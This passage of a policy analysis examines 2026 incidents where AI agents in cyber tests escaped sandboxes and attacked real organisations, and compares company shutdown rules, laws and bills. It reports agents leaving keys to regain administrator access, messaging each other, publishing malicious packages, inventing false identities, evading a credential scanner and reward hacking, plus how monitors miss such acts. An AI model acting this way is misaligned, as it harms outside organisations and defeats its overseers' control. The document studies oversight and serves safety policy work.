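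OpenAI took longer to shut down the model than to shut down the test. By 23 July staff had reported that all work involving that family of models had ended, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model behind the attack. In a 28 July update to its first public account, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated the model. On 29 July staff found another checkpoint, or saved version, from the same family still in light use and shut that down too. Unlike a pipeline controller checking whether a valve is closed, a company needs a complete list of running copies to be sure it has stopped a model.

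A stopped agent can also leave behind keys that keep a breach open. On 19 July, after the earlier runs had ended, agents using a different model found keys that the earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator access.

### How long OpenAI took

OpenAI had published no rule that required it to stop a test on signs like these, so strictly speaking there was no shutdown gap. In its August report, OpenAI said it was still developing triggers for escalating such behaviour. The delay can still be measured, but its length depends on which signal is counted as the first.

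| Starting point | Time until OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July |
|---|---|
| Late May, when a team saw the message board and internet access | Nearly eight weeks |
| Alert on 27 June | 22 days |
| Security incident on 5 July | 14 days |
| Alert on 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes |

The first three figures include the break in testing before 7 July. The late May figure is the fairest, because that was when the signs first reached anyone at OpenAI. The last figure makes the response look much faster than it was.

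### "Could have" or "should have"

The two accounts OpenAI published on 26 August describe the early warnings differently. The technical report acknowledges that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", while the article released with it says "should have", which is an admission of fault. The article also attributes the incident partly to weaknesses in how the company passed on and responded to early warning signs.

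The technical report puts more emphasis on the models. It attributes their misbehaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Two of these were predictable, since large sets of tasks usually contain some broken ones and OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent. The messages were more surprising, but staff had seen them at least twice before the attack.

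A harsher and probably better view is that the most serious failure was how people responded. They seem to have judged the early signs by the harm done so far, which was slight, when they could have asked what it meant that agents were doing something the sandbox was supposed to prevent. This is hard to settle because the technical report contains almost nothing about what the staff were thinking.

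The outside review doesn't fill that gap. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at the agents' activity from 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the company's handling of its investigation. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, adds in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that they did not assess the safeguards or the extent of the compromise, and did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

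OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the review, although METR states that, apart from cases it points out, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. The review is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't confirm who at OpenAI knew what or why they let the tests continue. For that, the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account. More may come out in legal proceedings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and that other states have asked it to preserve documents.

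### The model that OpenAI did pause

OpenAI reacted differently to another model that got round its sandbox. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods and used by a limited group of staff. In one test it was told to post results only to an internal chat service, but it spent an hour finding a way past the sandbox's restrictions and posted them on a public website. In another case it got round a scanner that had blocked it from using a credential. OpenAI paused access to the model because of incidents like these, although neither seems to have done serious harm.

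Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. That judgment is debatable, because one missed command would have ended every process the model had permission to end on a machine if it hadn't timed out.

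The monitor can pause a session until the user has looked at it, which is a cautious default. The weakness is that the user, who usually wants the work finished, decides whether to continue.

OpenAI hasn't dated the misbehaviour or the pause, so outsiders can't tell how quickly it acted. Access had been back for several weeks by 20 July, so the pause probably came around the time of the May and June warnings about the other agents. OpenAI may therefore have stopped one model for breaking out of its sandbox while letting others continue. A likely reason is that staff were using the paused model for ordinary work, where a break-out is plainly wrong, whereas in a hacking test it can look like part of the exercise. OpenAI also deliberately left the new safeguards off in the cyber tests, so what it had learned from the pause did not protect Hugging Face.

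### Anthropic stops on a possibility

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began checking its own cyber tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), reviewers found records that day suggesting Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic immediately stopped all its cyber tests and confirmed three incidents the following day.

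Anthropic acted on the possibility of a breach and established the facts afterwards, which is close to how the "ruled out" wording would work. If the suspicion had been wrong, the company might have lost only a day or so of testing.

An outside company, Irregular, supplied the sandboxes for these tests, and a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In the incident Anthropic later judged the worst, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out that its target was a real company and continued the attack.

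The decision to stop took less than a day, but the breaches had started months earlier. The first three incidents found went back as far as April. Anthropic's initial search covered 141,006 runs but missed a group of records that contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything either.

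In judging whether this shutdown was slow, a record that nobody has read probably shouldn't count as a signal, because people can't act on evidence they haven't seen. But if the delay is counted only from discovery, a company that never checks its records would never be late. An investigator should therefore report both the time from the breach to its discovery and the time from discovery to the shutdown. For Anthropic, these were about six months and less than a day.

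### When the model explains itself

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the model, because Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. The later assessment withdrew that judgement. Researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer evidence that the internet was real, and the model still took offensive actions unless the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that its reasoning had been biased towards conclusions that let it finish the task.

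After the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed the incident, because the monitor also treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. If a rule requires two independent sources, as the invented pipeline's did, a model's explanation of its own behaviour and a monitor that relies on that explanation count as at most one source of evidence against a breach.

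### Pauses in training, and flags that reviewers dismissed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company also suspended its unreleased models' higher-risk training environments (scored tasks on which a model practises) for several weeks. During the pause it built a system that detects attempts to escape. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better detector. OpenAI took a similar step after its own incident, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks.

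Anthropic had stopped or reversed training before the July incidents too. In February it noticed a model finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. Pipelines and reactors can't be rolled back in this way. Rolling back a model can remove a habit it has just learned, which OpenAI could not do by rebuilding its server. But it works only if the company knows when the habit began and has saved a version of the model from before then.

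In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for faults such as broken tasks or rewards for cheating, and put those back only after fixing them.

Anthropic admits that human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings from its automated monitors as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It hasn't published how often this happened. The reviewers were under pressure because by spring the company was producing environments faster than it could check them.

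These warnings were about faulty tasks rather than breaches, but Anthropic suspects that such faults contributed to the July incidents. Its experiments also found that training a model on tasks that reward cheating can make it willing to break out of a simulated sandbox. The dismissed warnings may therefore have been early evidence of a later breach. The analyst at Marshall who said to "just call it a false alarm" made a similar mistake. In both cases, the person closing the warning did not have to show why it was false. Anthropic says it is now tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings.

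### One hour at the UK institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had the fastest documented response to an alert. AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real software project. They ended every run of the test and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. They reviewed all 122 runs only after taking these steps, and found unauthorised actions in ten.

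The agents went beyond the permitted scope of the test but did not escape from a sandbox, since AISI had deliberately given them internet access. That access made the breach harder to detect, because going online was not itself a warning sign. The misbehaviour began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it through general security monitoring because the test had no live monitoring. In the most serious case, an agent invented false identities to persuade a project's maintainer to accept the malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

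| Organisation | Earliest known breach | When staff first noticed | When the tests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May | Late May | 19 July |
| Anthropic | January | 23 July | 23 July |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 28 July |

OpenAI noticed its problem far sooner than Anthropic noticed its own, but then took much longer to act. Better monitoring would have helped Anthropic most, while OpenAI already had the evidence and needed a rule for using it.

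The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI. Anthropic and AISI made their decisions after 21 July, when everyone in the field had just learned that a test could end in a real break-in. OpenAI's staff had no such example in June. AISI also had only 122 runs to stop, and its staff had found malicious code on a public website, which is harder to dismiss than a scan of an internal network. But by 5 July, OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over one of its servers, and it could see that this was serious without an outside example.

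### Google, Meta and an agent that stops itself

More breaches came to light after Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that Irregular told Google in late July that its Gemini model had broken into three real companies in May, during one of Irregular's tests. In TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, Google vice president Heather Adkins says Google made sure the three companies were told and worked on changes to the testing process.

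Meta confirmed a case of its own on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes it to a configuration error that left internet access open. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Meta was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective. Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test* reports that Meta did not consider the incident a sandbox escape.

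The full extent of the breaches at OpenAI also took time to emerge. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, OpenAI later revealed that its agents had hacked RubyGems, a community-run software distribution service, in May, before any of the decisions in June and July.

Google saw no need to announce its incidents, because they had not harmed the companies. It also did not regard them as misbehaviour by the model, since Gemini stopped in all three cases once it realised that the systems were real. But Gemini stopped only after it had broken in, and a company shouldn't rely on a model to stop itself. An Anthropic research model had also stopped by itself after recognising a real target. When researchers reran that incident from various points, the model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so the original stop may have been luck.

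## What company rules and laws now require for AI

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company had no published rule for stopping a test. It described one the following month, and Anthropic changed its rules at about the same time. Most of the laws that now apply to AI developers require them to report serious incidents but let them decide whether to stop.

### OpenAI's 30 minutes

OpenAI's rule depends on monitors that check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of cheating, sabotage or attempts to get round safeguards. The most severe alerts, such as one about a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to "conclusively determine" that the alert is a false positive. If they can't, they are "expected to pause the relevant activity".

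The word "conclusively" in OpenAI's rule means that staff should pause even if they think an alert is probably false. This is a stricter test than the "reasonable assurance" that keeps a doubtful reactor pump in service. But staff are only "expected to" pause, and the same passage gives the people paged "the option" to end an experiment. OpenAI also names no consequence for a team that lets the half hour run out. Press reports that staff "must" pause make the rule sound firmer than OpenAI's own text does.

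OpenAI has a separate goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. If notification took 30 minutes and diagnosis took another 30, an agent could keep working for an hour even though OpenAI had met every target. Meeting those targets would still have been a great improvement in July. On 19 July, stopping the agents an hour after the alert, at 13:03, would have been about 100 minutes before they read OpenAI's stored passwords and keys.

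OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. This would not end a test if the team responded, argued about the alert for 40 minutes and left the test running. A timer would cover both cases if it paused the test after 30 minutes unless somebody had recorded why the alert was false.

The conditions for restarting a system are the least developed part of these rules. OpenAI plans to decide who can pause an activity and who can approve restarting it, but it hasn't published what they would need to see first. For the models it shut down in July, it requires a restricted environment, monitoring and a review before any of them runs again.

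### The 27 June alert under the new rule

OpenAI's 30-minute limit might not have applied to the alert of 27 June, when agents were scanning the company's research network. OpenAI describes the limit as part of its system for monitoring models' reasoning, but that alert came from a cybersecurity tool, so on a narrow reading the limit would not have covered it. Staff would also have had to class the scanning as severe, and they might not have done so during a test in which agents had been told to attack software.

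If the rule did apply, its literal wording would have required a pause that day, a week before the agents' activity brought the store down. The responders could explain the alert, but it wasn't false, because the agents were scanning the network. A tired responder could still have written "false positive, hacking test" and carried on. OpenAI could prevent this by defining a false positive as an alert where no agent crossed a boundary.

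OpenAI is also drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a set response for each level of severity, and this related change may help more. Its examples include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, which is what the responders saw in June and let pass.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. If that is right, a 30-minute limit would have left plenty of time to stop the attack. OpenAI now aims to run these monitors on every workload in which a model can use tools.

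### Anthropic's rule allows no time for diagnosis

Anthropic fully automated the decision to stop a task in its own high-risk tests. A classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into types, checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly getting internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

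Stopping before investigating makes sense here because a needless shutdown costs little. Suppose losing one task wastes $50 of computing and a break-in at another company does $10 million of harm. By the break-even formula, a 1 in 200,000 chance of a break-in justifies ending the task. No investigation before the stop could be worth its cost.

But ending one task doesn't end the test. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and they left notes and stolen keys where later agents could find them. If a classifier had ended the first ten runs, the next agent could have started from what those ten had learned. Anthropic hasn't published how many flags would stop a whole test, or under what conditions the test could restart. A running total of flags across tasks would fill that gap.

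Anthropic uses a similar classifier in training. Because a model in training learns from rewards, being stopped and losing a reward could teach it to hide from the monitor. Anthropic says it modified the classifier to avoid creating that incentive.

Outside organisations that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards have to commit to much the same practice. They should give their monitor the limits of the exercise, and it should end the exercise and alert a human if the model exceeds them. They should also check that the sandbox is sealed before every test, and have the model try to escape under close supervision. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the tester to find out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of bounds. The UK institute's July test, in which agents had internet access and nobody was watching live, would have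 failed that check.

### What the companies' safety frameworks add

Developers also publish general safety frameworks, which mostly concern what a model can do rather than whether it has escaped. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common element of these frameworks. Typically, a company commits to stop development if a dangerous capability appears before suitable protections are in place.

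*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most companies used loose phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final decision. Several also measured their risk against their competitors', so if one company lowered its standards, others could have a reason to lower theirs. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

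The 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind focused on whether to release a model. If a model had reached a danger threshold, Google DeepMind could put it on general release only after a governance body accepted the case that it was safe. Anthropic's 2025 policy was more specific about models already in use. If a released model turned out to need stronger protection than it had, and stopgap measures weren't enough, Anthropic would replace it with a less capable one.

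In May 2025 Anthropic applied the "ruled out" wording to a capability. It had not established that its new model, Claude Opus 4, could seriously help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore released Opus 4 under the stricter protections it had designed for models with that capability. This decision was easier than stopping a pipeline because Anthropic could add protections and still sell the model.

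### Laws in force

The United States has no federal law of this kind. In September 2026 six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a one-page voluntary agreement. The accord's controls include monitoring models during training and preventing them from gaining unintended access to other systems. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the companies say only that they "believe" they "should" do these things, and that a government lawyer would strike such wording from a binding agreement. OpenAI's phrase "expected to" is weak in the same way.

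Several states have gone further. *United States*, Tam's summary of the new rules for businesses, lists California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027; and an Illinois requirement for yearly independent audits from 2028.

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act requires reporting within 72 hours. Neither law specifies a signal that requires a developer to stop a running model.

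California's definition of an incident also depends heavily on harm. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring can count without causing harm, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to bring it out and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

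The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

These periods begin when the company learns of its model's part in the incident. OpenAI would have met all of them in July, because it told Hugging Face the day after the 19 July alert and the public a day later. Its long delay came earlier, while staff were looking at signs they did not regard as a serious incident. A reporting deadline can't shorten that kind of delay, for the same reason that PHMSA's 30-minute limit on closing valves would not have shortened the 17-hour delay at Marshall.

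Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for these models, and it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. But this power applies to models on the market, and it would be harder to use against a model that a company runs only in its own tests, like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

Governments can sometimes stop a model under laws written for another purpose. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that access to two Anthropic models stopped on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

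### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026) is the bill closest to a shutdown trigger. It would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down, but would not require them to use that ability on their own initiative. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

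A stop would come by order of the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a model does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- a model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
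- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)

Only the second kind requires harm, so the signals are much more sensitive than California's. The evidential standard is the weak part, because requiring that an incident "has occurred" amounts to requiring a "confirmed" one. The Secretary must also consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and has no deadline for deciding, so the model keeps running in the meantime.

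The bill also mentions a lower standard, "evidence of a credible risk", at which a company could slow down or suspend the model, disable one capability, or move users to a backup or an earlier version. These options are sensible, particularly for a hospital or power company that depends on the model. But the department would only have to consider requiring companies to have these abilities.

Once the Secretary has issued an order, doubt favours stopping. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to court. The bill doesn't set out what a company must show to have an order lifted.

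Breaking the rules could cost up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order. For a company that earns $500 million a year from a model, the larger fine is about 15 times the model's daily revenue, but a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year would lose more revenue by stopping than it would pay in fines. The government could also ask a court to intervene, so a large company couldn't safely plan to pay the fine and carry on.

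### The exclusion for tests

An event counts under the Kill Switch Act only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) This exclusion makes sense because developers run tests to provoke bad behaviour, and counting each success as an incident would give them a reason to test less.

But almost all the known breaches of 2026 began in tests. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack began in a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released, and either fact might put it outside the bill. The second exclusion is less clear than the first, because the attack also used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

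The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment". A regulator could argue that agents attacking another company's servers have left that environment, so the red-teaming exclusion no longer applies. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on their test. Lawmakers could settle this by ending the exclusion once a model affects any system outside the test.

Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The text is dated 13 July, so its drafters wrote it before the public knew that a test could end in a real break-in. In late November the bill was still in committee, though Lieu hoped to pass it before the current Congress ended.

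### Bills that check a model before release

Three other proposals focus more on checking a model before anyone uses it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The developer would bear the burden of proof, so an unresolved question would delay the release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

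The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors published an outline two weeks before the draft, in Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would make a missed breach more expensive for a company deciding whether to shut down a system.

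Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened during the kind of test that is run before release. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have seen the warnings in May and June. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as it passed, which could be its most useful part for incidents like these. Most of its other measures would take 18 months to start, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the act's biggest problem.

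The default when no one decides in time matters as much in these schemes as in an incident rule. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that would require a government evaluation before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the evaluator couldn't block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. If the agency were too understaffed to finish on time, the developer could then release without a completed evaluation.

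### Anthropic's two proposals

Anthropic's position changed during the autumn, and in October it was circulating a draft bill that set strict conditions for blocking a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government would have to foresee that the model could soon kill or badly injure over 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Outside evaluators who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it, whereas the worst of the attack on Hugging Face took less than 13 hours.

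Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending one, which might rule out a repeat of the halt in June.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a broader plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It proposes laws covering risk assessment, testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and the overall pace of development. The government could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed set limits without matching improvements in safeguards (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026). This trigger is much better than the one in October's draft because a regulator could apply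 it without waiting for a catastrophe to be imminent.

The speed limit would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model could help develop its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. Waiting gives people time to find problems, but it works as a safety rule only if the wait is extended when doubts remain.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception for the plan outside Anthropic. Some critics think it is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, supports much of the plan but doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that a determined company couldn't game.

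Amodei rejects a general pause but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This repeats the "confirmed" wording, and the company again decides what counts as confirmation. thezvi sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find out it was wrong. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups argued that the government should set binding standards because companies can't be trusted to write their own.

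Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and some Republicans may support new AI rules. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) expects such rules to be hard to pass, partly because President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

### The rules compared

The table covers the two company rules, the laws and the main bills. A dash marks a detail that Hashim and colleagues don't give for a proposal.

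| Rule | Signal | Evidential standard | Time limit | Default | Who can stop | Restart condition | Stop or report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | Severe monitor alert | Alert conclusively false | 30 minutes | Pause "expected" | Paged teams | Not published | Stop, in soft wording |
| Anthropic's rule for tests | Escape attempt or unexpected internet access | Classifier flag | None | Task ends | Software | Not published | Stop one task |
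| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Incident discovered | 15 days to report | Keeps running | Developer | None | Report |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Safety incident | Incident identified | 72 hours to report | Keeps running | Developer | None | Report |
| EU AI Act and code | Serious incident | Company aware of model's role | 2 to 15 days to report | Keeps running | Developer or Commission | None fixed | Report, and withdraw if required |
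| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Covered incident outside tests | Incident "has occurred" | 15 days to report, none for an order | Keeps running until ordered | Homeland Security Secretary | None | Report, and stop if ordered |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Planned release | Regulator approves | – | No release | Commerce regulator | – | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Planned use or release, or an emergency | Government standards met | – | No release if standards unmet | Commerce Secretary | – | Stop if ordered |

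## How a shutdown trigger for AI deployments could be built

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a shutdown rule with all six parts, because both leave out the restart condition. A company that wanted a complete rule could take some parts from published proposals and infer the rest from shutdown practice at pipelines, reactors and refineries. It would first need to know how much it could trust its monitors.

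### How often a flag is right

Suppose a company runs AI agents 100,000 times a day, and one run each day breaches a safety boundary. An automated monitor checks every run and flags 95 percent of breaches and 0.1 percent of harmless runs. On an average day it raises about 100 false flags and 0.95 true ones, so about 1 percent of flags are correct.

The company then adds a second monitor to check the flagged runs. This monitor recognises 80 percent of breaches and wrongly confirms 1 percent of harmless runs. If the two monitors' errors are independent, the second confirms about one false flag and 0.76 true ones each day, so a confirmed flag is right about 43 percent of the time. OpenAI similarly uses automated investigators that work in several stages, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

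The second monitor also clears a real breach about once every five days. The company should therefore end a run at the first flag, and use the second monitor only to decide whether to stop anything larger than that run.

AI monitors may not be independent of each other, since they may be versions of the same model or read the same written reasoning. Suppose a tenth of the first monitor's false flags come from something that also triggers a false flag from the second, such as an authorised hacking exercise. About 11 false flags a day then pass both checks, and only 6.5 percent of confirmed flags are correct. Shared causes of failure similarly reduced the benefit of backup channels in reactor trip systems. AI developers don't seem to have published figures on how often their monitors make the same mistake, so a company would have to measure this itself.

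The result depends even more on how common breaches are. If a real breach happened once every 100 days instead of once a day, less than 1 percent of confirmed flags would be correct, even with independent monitors.

Real monitors may raise fewer false flags than the one in this example. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate alerts from tens of millions of runs over five months, and none at the highest severity. That is at most one alert in 10,000 runs, a tenth of the rate assumed here, and many of those alerts came from staff testing for bad behaviour. The monitor also caught everything employees reported separately, but the figures can't include breaches that both missed.

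### Four stops with different thresholds

An AI company can stop one run, a whole workload (all the runs in one test, training job or customer's task), a model, or a public service. The table applies the break-even formula to each. All the costs are invented, and the first two rows reuse those from the earlier examples of ending a task and pausing a test.

| Stop | What has to be likely enough | Cost if needless | Further harm it would prevent | Break-even probability |
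|---|---|---|---|---|
| End one run | This run has breached a boundary | $50 | $10 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| Suspend a workload | Other runs in it are involved | $200,000 | $10 million | 2% |
| Withdraw a model inside the company | The model would do the same in other workloads | $20 million | $50 million | 29% |
| Stop a public service | The public version is doing serious harm or soon will | $300 million | $300 million | 50% |

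A single flag has a 1 percent chance of being correct, which is nearly 2,000 times the threshold for ending the run. Ending all 100 flagged runs would cost about $5,000 a day.

When a flag is confirmed, there is a 43 percent chance that one run breached a boundary, but the larger stops depend on other facts. Suspending the workload is justified if at least one in 22 breaches involves other runs. If the monitors tend to make the same mistakes, so that a confirmed flag is right only 6.5 percent of the time, at least about three in ten breaches would have to involve other runs to justify the suspension.

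To withdraw the model, the company would need to think about two thirds of breaches came from a tendency that would also appear in other workloads. Neither monitor can show this, so staff would have to read the records and try the model in other settings. On these figures, one confirmed flag could never justify stopping the public service, because 43 percent is below the threshold even if every breach threatened the public. To stop it, the company would need a breach that staff had verified, or similar reports from unrelated users.

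The idea of graduated stops predates today's agents. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five kinds of restriction: limits on particular users, on how often they can use a model, on its abilities, on what they can use it for, and, finally, shutdown. It recommends a low threshold for mild measures and a high one for severe measures. The paper covers models that people use through a developer's servers, and some of its measures, such as a cap on prompts per hour, are better suited to preventing misuse than escape. Its proposed limits on tools and autonomy are more useful for agents.

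A company can limit a shutdown to the affected parts of a system only if it knows what the breach has reached. Japan's AI Safety Institute (2026) warns in *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* that organisations that can't establish the scope of an incident may suspend an entire system unnecessarily. Its guidance sorts AI systems by whether the operator can observe them and whether the operator can control them. Operators who can't control a system can't stop a breach they observe, and those who can control it but not observe it will tend to shut down more than necessary. Better records would therefore help prevent both needless shutdowns and missed breaches.

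### A draft rule

The company might write its rule for suspending a workload like this:

| Part | Draft rule | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A confirmed flag, any event that contradicts the workload's safety case, or several lesser events with a common cause | Published proposals for reporting incidents, extended to stopping |
| Evidential standard | Sure that no agent crossed a boundary, on two sources that don't rely on the agents' own explanations | Inferred from pipelines and from Anthropic's incidents |
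| Diagnosis time limit | 30 minutes, with the workload paused meanwhile | OpenAI's limit, with the pause inferred from the costs |
| Default | The workload stays stopped, and also stops if the control system fails | A published design for loss of control, and OpenAI's practice |
| Authority to stop | The security engineer on duty, without asking a manager | A published scenario, and the pipeline example |
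| Restart condition | Staff have found the cause, replaced exposed keys and retested the agents, and someone outside the project agrees | Published proposals, with details inferred from Marshall and Davis-Besse |

The signal depends on the company having written down its boundaries. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a model, and treat "any event which weakens a claim" in it as an incident. Developers would have to report an incident to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate containment and later require every relevant developer to fix its procedures.

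Ortega's proposal covers reporting on publicly released models. Using its definition of an incident to decide when to stop a company's own tests goes beyond the proposal, but the definition suits this use well because it includes crossed boundaries that haven't yet caused harm. If a safety case claims that the agents in a test can't communicate, a single message between them counts as an incident. OpenAI staff saw such messages in May.

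Ortega acknowledges that a developer could avoid incidents by claiming very little. One suggested remedy is for the government to review each case before release. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research workload that involves agents, so it should already have a list of claims to check events against.

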